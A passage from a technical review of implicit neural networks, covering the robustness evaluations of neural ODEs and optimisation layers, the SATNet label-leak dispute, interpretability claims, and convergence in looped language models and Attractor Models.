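| TisODE, T = 10 | 88.00% | 86.32% | 4.06% |
| SODEF, T = 6 | 88.00% | 87.20% | 4.33% |
| SODEF, T = 8 | 88.00% | 86.33% | 78.80% |
| SODEF, T = 10 | 88.10% | 86.75% | 79.10% |

SODEF's accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 4% to 79% when the integration time T increases from 6 to 8. The longer time could remove perturbations, as intended, but it could also remove the gradients that many attacks rely on. Results from the gradient-free Square attack can't show which happened, because the attack is too weak in this setting. Even the network without an ODE keeps 84.52% accuracy under Square, although AutoAttack shows that this network has no robustness.

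Another of their experiments suggests that SODEF has obfuscated gradients. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 55.59% under a direct PGD attack but only 34% under perturbations transferred from an ordinary ResNet-18. An attack designed for another network should be weaker than one that uses the target's own gradients. Kang and colleagues mention gradient masking as a possible reason, and argue that 34% is still far better than the accuracy of other neural ODEs under direct attack.

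They also attached SODEF to a network already trained with TRADES. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.69% to 57.76% for perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, and from 59.42% to 67.75% for perturbations of length 0.5. One of AutoAttack's four attacks, which searches for the nearest class boundary, lowered accuracy to 54.18% without SODEF, but only from 85.18% to 82.92% with it. *Noisy Learning for Neural ODEs Acts as a Robustness Locus Widening* (2022) notes that AutoAttack was built for static networks and can fail on networks that compute their output iteratively.

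In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) therefore ignored SODEF's gradients. They attacked the underlying TRADES network with 100 steps of an adaptive version of PGD, using three losses, and then tested SODEF on the resulting images. Kang and colleagues had also transferred images, but they took them from AutoAttack, which returns the original image whenever it fails. Because the TRADES network is fairly robust, most of those images were unperturbed.

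| Perturbation | TRADES network alone | SODEF, images from AutoAttack | SODEF, images from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| Length 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The entire gain disappears, and SODEF takes twice as long to run. Croce and colleagues conclude that SODEF weakens the network it is meant to protect, but the differences are only 17 and 9 images out of 1,000, so it is safer to conclude that SODEF adds no robustness. An attack designed for SODEF might lower its scores further. Croce and colleagues did not retest the 79% on CIFAR-100, which is even less plausible because it comes from a network without adversarial training.

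### Inputs that make the solver work harder

An attacker can also slow the network down without changing its answer. An ordinary feedforward network does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, but an adaptive solver takes more steps when its error estimates are high. In *AntiNODE*, Haque, Chen and colleagues (2023) search for inputs that force a neural ODE to take more and smaller steps. They tested two datasets and three solvers and report that such inputs "decrease up to 335% efficiency". Efficiency can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure probably means the workload rose by up to 335%, to more than four times its normal level.

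The inputs also worked on solvers and networks they were not made for, so an attacker may not need access to the target. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of attacks on running time and energy use, describes neural ODEs as a broader target than networks that save energy by skipping zeros.

Using a fixed number of steps prevents the attack, but the solver can then no longer control its error. If the number of steps is capped instead, the network must return an inaccurate state or no answer when the solver reaches the cap, so the attack causes an error rather than a delay. DEQs should also be vulnerable, because an input that moves the state to a steeper part of the layer would slow the solver.

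### Optimisation problems without a solution

In an optimisation layer, an attacker may be able to remove the solution altogether. The layer often has to satisfy equations Az = b, where the earlier part of the network computes A from the input. Consider

z₁ + z₂ = 2

z₁ + (1 + ε)z₂ = 3

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives εz₂ = 1. With ε = 1, the solution is (1, 1). With ε = 0.01 it is (−98, 100), and with ε = 0.0001 it is (−9,998, 10,000). At ε = 0 there is no solution, because the same sum would have to equal both 2 and 3. The matrix A is then singular, meaning it has no inverse. The usual warning sign is a large condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value. It is 6.9 at ε = 1, 402 at ε = 0.01 and infinite at ε = 0.

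Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond NaN*, searched for inputs that make the matrix A singular, so that the solver returns NaN ("not a number") instead of a decision. They tried three methods, all using gradient descent on the input. The first picks a target matrix with one row or column of zeros and looks for an input that produces it. The second targets the nearest singular matrix, and the third increases the condition number.

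They attacked OptNet's solver in three tasks. In the first, the network assigns random inputs to bins. In the second, it solves 4 × 4 "jigsaw" Sudoku puzzles from images whose colours mark the regions. In the third, it reads a traffic sign and chooses a car's speed and acceleration. The table shows how often each method produced NaN.

| Task | Zero row or column | Nearest singular matrix | Higher condition number |
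|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, 40 × 50 matrix | 100% | 0.67% | 85.33% |
| Assignment, 50 × 50 matrix | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100% | 6.67% | 53.33% |
| Speed planning | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The crudest method, which sets a row of the matrix to zeros, works best because the matrix stays singular when the computer rounds its entries. The nearest singular matrix usually stops being exactly singular after rounding. The third method often stalls at a condition number that is high but not high enough to break the solver.

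In the two image tasks, the attacker could change any pixel by any amount, so the inputs that crash the layer need not resemble ordinary ones, though Wong and colleagues also show examples close to the original image. The results show that such inputs exist and are easy to find, but give little evidence about small perturbations. The attack also requires A to depend on the input. Ordinary Sudoku has the same rules for every puzzle, so a layer that learns them as fixed constraints is not vulnerable. A monDEQ is also safe from this kind of failure, because its monotonicity condition keeps every singular value of I − W at or above m.

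The proposed repair limits the condition number of the matrix A to a chosen value B. It computes the singular values of A, raises any below σ_max/B to that level, and rebuilds the matrix. With B set to 2, 10, 100 or 200, none of the attacks produced NaN. The repair takes less time than the optimisation. It also seemed to stabilise training. In speed planning, the average loss over 30 runs fell from 7,929 to 6.6 with B = 2, though the original runs varied so much that a few with very high losses probably account for most of the difference.

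The repaired layer can return a finite answer that is wrong. In the example with ε = 0.01, setting B = 100 raises the smaller singular value from 0.005 to 0.02, and the solution becomes (−23.4, 25.8). Substituting this solution into the original equations gives 2.37 and 2.63 instead of 2 and 3. Wong and colleagues prove that the relative error is at most κ/B, which here is 402%, and they suggest passing this bound on to whatever system uses the output. For an exactly singular matrix, the bound is infinite. If the equations encode a rule such as stopping at a sign, the repaired layer may return a plausible number that breaks the rule, which could be harder to notice than NaN.

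The repair also covers only one way a problem can have no solution. The constraints z = 2 and z ≤ 1 contradict each other even though the condition number is 1, the best possible value. Wong and colleagues also found bugs in widely used solvers, some of which return wrong answers for singular matrices or solutions that violate the constraints.

### Noise, new surroundings and extrapolation

In practice, networks are exposed to noise and unfamiliar conditions more often than to attacks. Yan and colleagues also tested images with random Gaussian noise. The standard deviations below use a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

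| Data and noise | Training images | Convolutional | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | Clean | 56.4% | 73.2% |
| MNIST, 100 | Clean and noisy | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| SVHN, 35 | Clean | 60.9% | 78.2% |
| SVHN, 35 | Clean and noisy | 90.6% | 95.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes, 25 | Clean | 40.8% | 48.7% |
| ImageNet, ten classes, 25 | Clean and noisy | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Gradient obfuscation can't explain these gains, because random noise doesn't depend on gradients. The neural ODE has a real advantage when neither network is trained on noisy images. But adding noisy images to the training set helps far more than changing the architecture, and removes most of the difference between the networks. Gaussian noise is only one kind of corruption, and good results on it need not carry over to blur, fog or changes in lighting.

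Liquid networks have had a more realistic test. In 2023, Makram Chahine and colleagues trained drones to fly to a target using camera images by imitating human demonstrations, then flew them in surroundings that looked very different. They reported that the skill transferred robustly only with liquid networks, both in the original form with a differential equation and in the closed form. The closed form is an explicit layer, so a solver can't explain the difference. A more likely cause is that the input controls each neuron's time constant in both versions. The flights are good evidence about robustness to changes of scenery in this task, but they didn't involve an attacker, and the comparison covers only the networks they chose and trained.

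Implicit layers may help with extrapolation, which means giving good answers outside the range of the training data, because they can compute for longer when a problem is harder. The layer from the section on proofs, z − 0.5(xz − 1), has the fixed point 1/x. Ten passes from zero bring the state to within 6% of the answer for x = 0.5, but for x = 0.1 it is still 60% short. A network with ten fixed passes that did well on inputs between 0.5 and 1 would therefore fail on smaller ones such as 0.1, while a solver that runs until the residual is small would succeed. This works only if the learned layer is still correct outside the training range, which no solver can ensure. In 2024, Juliette Decugis and colleagues reported that implicit models outperformed explicit ones under several kinds of shift in the data, including changes of place and time.

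A network could also recognise unfamiliar images and decline to classify them. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* does this with separate sets of stable rest points for familiar and unfamiliar images. Under attack, its detection score rose from 37.8% to 80.1% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, and from 29.0% to 67.0% with the roles reversed. The design relies on the same kind of stability as SODEF, which failed when tested with perturbations made for the same feature extractor without the stabilising layer. The same test would be the most informative one for this design.

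## Designs meant to be readable

The output of every implicit layer satisfies a condition, but this helps people understand the layer only if they can read the condition. Only conditions that people write are readable without further work, such as an engineer's requirement that a plan stay within a budget. Some conditions are learned in training in a form that software can translate into rules. Others contain an arbitrary neural network, as in an ordinary DEQ.

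Even a readable condition explains only part of an output. Suppose a network scores three projects, and a final layer divides a budget among them by finding the point z closest to the scores x:

minimise ‖z − x‖² subject to z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 1 and z ≥ 0

The layer turns scores of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2 into shares of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 by subtracting 0.2 from every score and replacing negative results with zero. Subtracting any other amount would give shares that don't add up to 1. Anyone can check this calculation, but it doesn't explain why the first project scored higher than the second, because the scores come from the network before the layer.

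### What OptNet learned

Amos and Kolter's main example for OptNet was 4 × 4 Sudoku. Linear equations can express the rules if each variable stands for a statement such as "the first cell contains a 3", with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, the four variables for a cell must add up to 1. Amos and Kolter gave the layer a generic set of equations Az = b and trained it on 9,000 solved puzzles, without telling it any rules. They report that it learned most of the correct constraints in three passes over the data, but their evidence is the error rate, and they do not show the learned matrix A. The layer also did much better on new puzzles than a ten-layer convolutional network, which overfitted.

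The matrix might not have looked like Sudoku anyway, because many sets of equations have the same solutions. Take these two rules:

z₁ + z₂ = 1

z₂ + z₃ = 1

The following pair is equivalent, but much harder to recognise:

3z₁ + 5z₂ + 2z₃ = 5

z₁ − z₃ = 0

The training does not favour the simpler pair. Someone who already knows the rules can check whether each one is a weighted sum of the learned equations, but anyone else must search for simple combinations and hope to recognise one.

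Later papers also evaluate the learned rules by their results. *LPGD* (2024) trains a similar layer on full 9 × 9 puzzles and reports the percentage of true constraints that its answers violate. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025) describes the task as learning the rules of Sudoku and compares how training converges with different gradient methods. A layer can do well on both measures even if nobody can read its equations.

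Amos and Kolter did show what the layer had learned in another experiment, which involved removing noise from signals made of flat stretches. The standard method, total variation denoising, finds a signal z close to the noisy one while keeping λ‖Dz‖₁ small, where each row of D subtracts one value from its neighbour. Starting from random numbers, OptNet learned a matrix D that was mostly zeros, with a few adjacent entries of alternating sign. Amos and Kolter call this "very interpretable", but the learned matrix performed badly.

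| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| OptNet, D learned from random numbers | 53.3 |
| Fully connected network | 29.8 |
| Total variation, D written by people | 16.5 |
| OptNet, starting from the written D | 14.4 |

They attribute the high error to excessive smoothing. Keeping the learned pattern of zeros and retraining the other entries reduced the error to slightly above that of total variation. The learned matrix was readable mainly because readers already knew the standard one. The best result came from using training to adjust a condition that people had written.

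### The SATNet dispute

Wang and colleagues trained SATNet, the layer that relaxes logical clauses into a problem about vectors, on 9,000 examples of 9 × 9 Sudoku. It solved 98.3% of 1,000 new puzzles, compared with 15.1% for a convolutional network that also received a map of the empty cells. The researchers then shuffled the variables in the same way for every puzzle, which destroys the layout of the grid but preserves the logic. SATNet still solved 98.3%, while the convolutional network solved none. This is good evidence that SATNet had learned relations between the variables and did not depend on the layout.

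In the visual version of the task, the digits are handwritten images. A convolutional network classifies each image, SATNet completes the board, and the two train together. This system solved 63.2% of new boards. Wang and colleagues estimated that the best possible result was about 75%, because the classifier is 99.2% accurate and a board has 36.2 given digits on average (0.992^36.2 ≈ 0.75). They concluded that the system had learned the rules directly from pictures.

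*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2020) showed that the result depended on leaked labels. The training loss compared the whole output board with the solution, including the cells already filled in. This is harmless for puzzles given as numbers, because SATNet copies those cells unchanged and they are always right. In the visual version, SATNet copies the classifier's predictions for those cells. If the classifier reads a 7 as a 1, the copied 1 raises the loss, and the gradient pushes the classifier towards reading the image as a 7. The classifier therefore received the correct label for every given digit.

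When Chang and colleagues left the given cells out of the loss, the system solved 0% of the boards, even in the training set, and the classifier did no better than chance. On puzzles presented as numbers, accuracy stayed at 97.6% after the same change. Even with the leak, eight of ten training runs of the visual system failed completely. In the two successful runs, the system started solving boards only after the classifier had learned to read digits from the leaked labels.

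Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, fixed the failed runs by correcting a bug in the gradient code and taking the predictions for given cells directly from the classifier. To train without labels for the given digits, they also sorted the images into nine groups by appearance and trained a classifier to recognise the groups. They then trained SATNet on the group numbers, using a loss that matches its answers for the empty cells with the solutions. If SATNet puts "group 4" where the solutions have a 7, then group 4 must be the sevens. The method needs about 88% of the images to be in the right group, and four out of ten runs of the sorting step fell short of that.

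*Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports a much higher score on the same boards, also without the labels, using a transformer that applies its layers repeatedly.

| System | Labels for the given digits | Boards solved |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet, original result | Leaked | 63.2% |
| SATNet, average of ten new runs | Leaked | 11.9% |
| SATNet, leak removed | None | 0% |
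| SATNet, code corrected | Provided | 66.5% |
| SATNet with sorted images | None | 64.8% |
| Recurrent transformer | None | 93.5% |

The transformer, which is the best system in the table and the only one with no readable condition, exceeds the supposed limit of 75%. This is possible because the rules of Sudoku can help identify an unclear digit. When trained on a harder set of puzzles in the same paper, Topan and colleagues' version of SATNet solved none.

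The dispute matters for interpretability because logical rules are meaningful only if their variables are meaningful too. Swapping the variables for 4 and 7 throughout leaves the rules of Sudoku unchanged, so a reader can't tell from the rules alone which variable stands for which digit. To understand the whole system, the reader must also check the classifier, which is an ordinary neural network.

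### Decoding the learned rules

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, tried to extract the rules that SATNet learns from puzzles given as numbers. A true clause would have only 1, −1 and 0 in its row of the matrix S, but training produces arbitrary real numbers. A layer trained on 4 × 4 Sudoku solved 99.89% of new puzzles, but when Li and colleagues rounded S to 1, −1 and 0, an exact solver using the resulting clauses solved no puzzles at any possible rounding threshold.

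With the true rules of Sudoku written into S, SATNet solved only 53.95% of the puzzles. The relaxation loses all the information in some rules, such as the rule that c is true when exactly one of a and b is true. This rule needs four clauses, whose effects on every pair of variables cancel out in SᵀS, so the relaxed problem treats all answers as equally good. Trained SATNet layers nevertheless learned such rules perfectly, so their weights cannot simply be the clauses.

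Li and colleagues instead decode the matrix C = SᵀS, which has one number for each pair of variables. A negative number rewards the two for being equal, and a positive number penalises them for it. The clause "not a, or b", for example, becomes three weighted statements:

- a is true: −1
- b is true: +1
- a equals b: +1

The total is −1 when a is true and b is false, which violates the clause, and 1 for the other three combinations, which satisfy it. The decoded rules for a whole puzzle are a long list of such statements, and an exact solver can search for the answer with the highest total.

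An exact solver using the decoded rules for 4 × 4 Sudoku got every test puzzle right. Li and colleagues also verified that these rules give the correct answer for every puzzle with a unique solution. SATNet's few mistakes came from its approximate solver, not from the rules it had learned. Decoding also made the rules editable. In a version of SATNet that learns C directly, adding the rule that a cell can't contain two digits corrected all remaining test mistakes.

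This is the best evidence that people can recover a learned condition, but the result is hard to read. A 4 × 4 puzzle has 64 variables, plus one that stands for "true", which makes 2,080 pairs. The standard logical form needs about three clauses per pair, or 6,240 in total, and the auxiliary variables that SATNet uses would add more, even though the rules of Sudoku fit in one sentence. A person can read any single clause, but checking them all took a computer and required the true rules for comparison, so the same check would be impossible in a task where nobody knows the rules.

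For 9 × 9 Sudoku, the decoded rules had hundreds of thousands of clauses, and two solvers ran for hours without confirming them or finding an error. SATNet solved 88.3% of the puzzles in this test, and each of its wrong answers was worse than the true solution under the decoded rules. The rules therefore describe what SATNet would do with a perfect solver, and predictions of its actual answers based on them would be wrong whenever its approximate solver fails.

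### Fewer weights

Another approach is to remove as many weights as possible. El Ghaoui and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits of the general implicit model, and they discuss it together with sparsity, which means having many weights equal to zero. The advantage they give for zeros scattered through the matrices is faster computation. Their proposal for feature selection is closer to interpretability. An input reaches the model only through the matrices B and D, so if its columns in both are zero, it has no effect on the output. To encourage this, El Ghaoui and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

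P = Σⱼ ‖(B; D)ⱼ‖

where (B; D)ⱼ is the column for input j in the two matrices combined. With ordinary length, a column containing 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty. Shrinking a column saves as much per unit of length when the column is short as when it is long, so training can push the columns of unhelpful inputs all the way to zero. A penalty on squared length would mostly leave them small. A list of ignored inputs would be useful to a reader, but the paper's experiments do not test the penalty.

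El Ghaoui and colleagues also display their matrix of sensitivity bounds as an image that shows which pixels could affect each class. A high bound doesn't prove that a pixel matters, because the calculation ignores signs. If two hidden units both equal the input u and the output is their difference, the output is always zero, but the bound for u is 2. They tested the bounds on ordinary networks by changing the 10% of inputs with the highest bounds. This caused errors on 71% of MNIST images and 36% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 75% and 33% when they chose the inputs by gradient. The bounds therefore picked out influential pixels about as well as gradients did, although a comparison with randomly chosen pixels would have made the test more informative.

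Tsai, Decugis and colleagues (2022), in *State-driven Implicit Modeling for Sparsity and Robustness in Neural Networks*, produce sparse implicit models from networks that are already trained. They run the network on a set of inputs U and record its outputs Y and its hidden states before and after the activation function, Z and X. Then they look for matrices with as few nonzero entries as possible that satisfy

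Z = AX + BU

Y = CX + DU

Because the states are already known, there is no fixed point to solve for during training, and a computer can fit each row of the matrices separately. To keep the problem convex, the method replaces the number of nonzero entries with a smoother penalty and allows small mismatches in the two equations. The new models had 28% fewer weights than the original network on Fashion-MNIST and 41% fewer on CIFAR-100, with no loss of accuracy. With 48% fewer weights, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by one percentage point.

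These reductions are useful, but they don't show that the models are easier to understand. The original Fashion-MNIST network has about 53,000 weights, and removing 28% leaves about 38,000. Tsai and colleagues plot the nonzero weights of that network and of a sparse model made from it. In the original, the connections form clear blocks from each layer to the next. The sparse model has fewer weights but is less orderly, because some of its connections run backwards and form loops. Some columns of B are entirely zero, which could identify ignored pixels, but those pixels might still affect the output through D. The experiments measure accuracy, the number of weights and robustness, but not whether the sparser model helps anyone explain or predict its answers.

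### Known physics and learned terms

In medical imaging and other sciences, people often know part of the condition before any training. A scanner records measurements y = Ax of an unknown image x, and its design determines A. Many images can fit the same measurements, so reconstruction methods add a regulariser r, which is low for plausible images:

minimise ½‖Ax − y‖² + r(x)

In 2021, Davis Gilton, Gregory Ongie and Rebecca Willett turned this approach into deep equilibrium models. In one version, the reconstruction is a fixed point of

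x = R(x − αAᵀ(Ax − y))

The expression in brackets moves the image towards agreement with the measurements, and a learned network R then makes the image more plausible. People can read the part that contains A, but R is an arbitrary network and need not correspond to any regulariser r, just as a monDEQ with asymmetric weights need not minimise any function.

The unreadable part of the equation, R, determines whatever the measurements leave open. Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels and gets 10. If R replaces both pixels with their average, the reconstruction is (5, 5). If R instead keeps the brighter pixel and sets the other to zero, (10, 0) is a fixed point. Both images fit the measurement, but only the second has a bright spot. A doctor couldn't tell from the readable part of the equation whether that spot was real.

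Howard Heaton and Samy Wu Fung address part of this problem in *Explainable AI via Learning to Optimize* (2023). Each output of their models solves an optimisation problem that combines known and learned terms. The user also receives certificates, each of which rates one property of the output, such as agreement with the measurements, as "pass", "warning" or "fail". Unlike the robustness certificates in earlier sections, these concern a single output and don't cover perturbed inputs. In the example with two pixels, both images would pass the check on the measurements, but a check on the learned term could flag an image that is unusual compared with the training data. The certificates show which property is suspect, but they don't explain how the learned term works.

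Researchers combine neural ODEs with known equations in a similar way. For a cup of coffee that is u degrees warmer than the room, one could write

du/dt = −ku + g(u)

The number k represents the rate at which the cup loses heat to the air, and the network g learns everything else. Suppose the true equation is du/dt = −0.1u − 0.001u², where the last term stands for evaporation. The model fits perfectly with k = 0.1 and g = −0.001u². It fits just as well with k = 0 if g learns both terms, so good predictions do not show that k has the right value.

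One remedy, which Yuan Yin and colleagues proposed in 2021, is to make the learned term as small as possible, so that the known equation explains as much as it can. This makes k unique, but not necessarily correct. If the data cover values of u evenly from 0 to 80, the average of g² is smallest when k = 0.16 and g = 0.06u − 0.001u². The model's predictions are still perfect, but it overestimates k by 60%, and its "evaporation" term warms the coffee whenever u is below 60. A term's physical name is reliable only if the data or a separate experiment determines the term's value. Here, measuring k separately, for example with a lid on the cup, would restore its meaning.

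### Auditing small networks

Researchers sometimes claim in passing that implicit layers are interpretable. *Understanding Representation of Deep Equilibrium Models from Neural Collapse Perspective*, by Sun and Shi, says that such layers "embed interpretability" in black-box networks, although the paper is about how DEQs arrange the features of different classes. A direct test would give people the condition that defines the model's output and ask them to predict its answers on new inputs or find a planted fault. Their results would be compared with those of people given an ordinary network of equal accuracy. The experiments in this section measure solved puzzles, reconstruction errors, numbers of weights and agreement with known rules, none of which requires a person to understand the model.

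In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Mathias Lechner and colleagues steered a car with a liquid network of only 19 neurons and 253 connections, whose wiring imitates the nervous system of a small worm. To support the claim that the network is auditable, they plotted the activity of individual neurons during driving and mapped which parts of the camera image most influenced the steering. They also added noise to the images, measured how much the maps and the driving changed, and compared the results with those of larger networks.

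A person can draw all 19 neurons on one page and follow each of them over time, which isn't possible with thousands. But a convolutional network with far more weights first reduces the camera image to 32 unlabeled features, which the neurons take as input. If the car missed a lane marking, an auditor could trace the error through the 19 neurons to one of the features, but would then have to explain the convolutional network as well.

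## What measurements of internal states show

A fixed point can help explain a network's answer only if the network reaches it. Ordinary DEQs often stop before that because the solver hits its iteration limit. Most recent measurements of convergence come from looped language models, which researchers can run for any number of passes.

### Looped language models

A looped language model runs the same block of layers several times for each token (a word or part of a word) before it predicts the next one. Many designs also have layers that run once before and after the loop. The block resembles the layer of a DEQ, but the designer chooses the number of passes, and training usually backpropagates through them. The loop's output is the state after, say, 4 or 32 passes, whether or not another pass would change it.

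Looping adds computation without adding weights, but *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that looped models have performed worse in most recent comparisons with ordinary models that use the same amount of computation.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether the internal states of four such models settle. They ran each model's loop for 128 passes on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For every layer, they measured the distance between the state after each pass and the state after the last pass.

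| Model | Weights | Layers in the loop | Passes in training | Input injection | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae | 0.77 billion | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | No | No |

The states of Huginn, Parcae and Retrofitted Llama (an ordinary model that researchers converted into a looped one) quickly settled into a cycle, while Ouro's kept drifting. For example, suppose a block has two layers, one that halves the state and one that adds 1. Starting from 0, the state after the second layer is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, while the state after the first layer approaches 1. Once it settles, the state alternates between 1 and 2, but after any given layer it is the same in every pass. Blayney and colleagues prove that whenever the block as a whole has a fixed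 point, every layer has its own in this sense, and that the attention patterns must settle along with the states.

Huginn's developers had noticed that some tokens' states circle indefinitely or slide steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found such behaviour in only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens, or 0.14% when a long description of the model's persona preceded the problem. But their test counts a token as settled if its state points within about 18 degrees of its final direction in at least 90% of the passes, so these figures leave out states that circle within that range. The researchers chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on this choice.

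Other measures can be small even when the state is not converging. If every pass adds 1 to the state, the difference between successive steps is zero, but the state keeps growing. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, therefore warns against treating a small difference between steps as a sign that the state has stabilised. The change relative to the state's size is also misleading in this example, since it falls to about 1% by the hundredth pass. Blayney and colleagues saw something similar in one kind of network without input injection. The state grew without limit, and it seemed to converge only because each pass changed the state's direction less than the one before.

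### The role of input injection

Blayney and colleagues ran 12-layer looped networks with random weights to separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Most arrangements of normalisation layers produced a stable fixed point with input injection, and none did without it. Ouro's arrangement was unstable even with injection.

Part of the explanation is how much of the old state each pass carries over. For networks that don't normalise the state between layers, one pass has the form

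z ← Az + Be + R(z, e)

where e is the embedded input and R contains the nonlinear layers. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so the old state never fades. The usual way of injecting the input multiplies the state by a random matrix whose spectral radius is below 1 in very wide networks. After training, the radius was 0.48 in Retrofitted Llama and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other converted models. Huginn's was 0.24, but Huginn normalises its state, so the formula does not apply to it.

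These figures are consistent with the observed convergence but don't prove it, because they leave out R. For example, if A is 0.5 and R(z, e) is 0.6z, each pass multiplies differences between states by 1.1, and the loop diverges.

Blayney and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number ρ replaced A, with at most 16 passes in training. At ρ = 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose when they ran the model for more passes than in training. At ρ = 0.25, both stayed steady up to 128 passes. Stability therefore keeps a model from getting worse with extra passes, but those passes may not help, since a converged model repeats the same calculation on the same state.

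### Repeated stages of inference

Blayney and colleagues also studied what the layers do during each pass. Earlier studies of ordinary language models had divided the layers into three stages, in which early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers build a representation of the text, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. To find the mixing stage, the researchers measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. For the middle stage, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the answer to a multiple-choice question from a layer's state. For the last stage, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state.

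Looped models repeat the stages in every pass. Ouro's pattern within a single pass resembles that of a whole Llama model, although Ouro was looped from the start of training. Parcae's pattern resembles that of a model with the same design trained with only one pass. Huginn's attention pattern matches that of no ordinary model the researchers examined, which they attribute to Huginn's repeated normalisation. In Huginn, the probes' accuracy on school science questions rises for about ten passes and then levels off, so the early passes improve the representation.

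The three models that settle keep the same stages however long they run, while Ouro's stages drift when it runs past its training depth. These measurements show how the layers divide the computation, but they can't be used to explain how a model arrived at a particular answer because they are averages over many texts.

### Attractor Models

If most looped models settle anyway, one could define the output as the state they settle to. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, do this in their Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, first computes a proposal y₀ for the output. A smaller network f then refines it, and the output is the fixed point

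y* = f(y* + y₀)

The model uses Anderson acceleration to search for y*, starting at y₀. For training, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad use the one-step gradient described in the first section. In a small test model, the exact implicit gradient lowered perplexity by only 0.14 but needed 4.8 times the memory and 2.7 times the time per step.

In the Attractor Model, 99.7% of tokens converged within the permitted number of steps when the proposal entered every pass, compared with 12.4% when it served only as the starting state. The Attractor Model had a perplexity of 34.1 and took 8.4 solver steps on average, while a DEQ of the same size had a perplexity of 42.2 and took 14.6 steps.

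The larger models have the following perplexities on held-out web text.

| Weights | Transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 14.03 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 |

Training took 25% to 31% less computation than it did for Parcae. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad say that their largest model outperforms a transformer with 1.3 billion weights trained on twice as much text, and it does on two of their four measures. The larger transformer has a slightly better perplexity, at 11.95, and a better score on the extended set of benchmarks.

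Most surprisingly, the number of solver steps fell to the minimum during training, instead of rising as it does in a DEQ. After training, the models performed best with a single refinement step, and the largest model was about as good with no refinement as at its fixed point. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalisation and suggest that the backbone learns from the fixed point, which acts as a moving target.

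With internalisation, the equation y* = f(y* + y₀) is of little use for interpreting where the answer comes from, because the backbone, an ordinary explicit transformer, has already computed the answer.

### Telling useful iteration from a no-op

A solver can also be unnecessary because it has no effect. *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization* (Singh, 2026) describes a DEQ whose update imitates a physical system with friction. A small neural network computes the starting state, and a decoder receives both the fixed point and the original input. The two tasks were to decide whether a statement follows from a set of rules and whether a path of at most k steps connects two points in a 16-point graph.

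In nearly every run, the fixed point was the starting state. On the second task, the solver moved the state by less than a millionth on average, although 99.9% of its searches ran for all 300 permitted iterations. The number of iterations was almost uncorrelated with the true path length (r = 0.009).

When a layer hardly changes its input, the solver can stop close to where it started. In the extreme case, f(z; x) = z, every state is a fixed point, and the solver returns its starting state with a residual of zero. Singh confirmed this by retraining with random noise added to the starting state. The solver then returned the noisy state, and the decoder learned to ignore it.

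The substitution test exposes such a no-op by giving the decoder the solver's starting state in place of its result. Singh's result tables cover 23 runs with a solver, and substitution did not change accuracy at all in 21 of them. (The paper's summary counts 18 of 19.) In another run, substitution raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. In the last run, the solver diverged and the decoder came to depend on its output, so substitution cut accuracy from 82% to 33%. But using zeros instead gave 83%, so the solver had contributed nothing useful there either.

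The more common test sets the solver's output to zero, which removes the starting state along with anything the solver added. This can make the solver seem to matter when it doesn't. In one run, accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, although all the useful information was in the starting state.

Singh's tasks and training setup did little to make the DEQ learn anything else. On the first task, a two-layer explicit network matched or beat it on average, and on the second, the decoder could do equally well using the input alone. The update also began close to the identity, and on the second task the training code passed no gradient to the network that computes the starting state. The study therefore shows that a DEQ can fail in this way with no sign of it in its accuracy, but not that such failures are common.

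The largest Attractor Model would also fail the substitution test, since removing its solver makes almost no difference. But unlike Singh's DEQ, which gained nothing over simpler networks, it appears to have benefited from the solver during training, because its backbone alone does better than larger transformers trained without one. An audit should therefore compare the full model both with the same model after its solver is bypassed and with a network trained without a solver.

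### Different starting states, different answers

A network is path-independent if it reaches the same final state from every starting state. According to Singh, Cem Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that path independence in equilibrium models correlates with the ability to make use of extra iterations. In Singh's DEQ, by contrast, the final state depends only on the starting state. Path independence doesn't guarantee a good answer, since a network that always ends at 0 is also path-independent.

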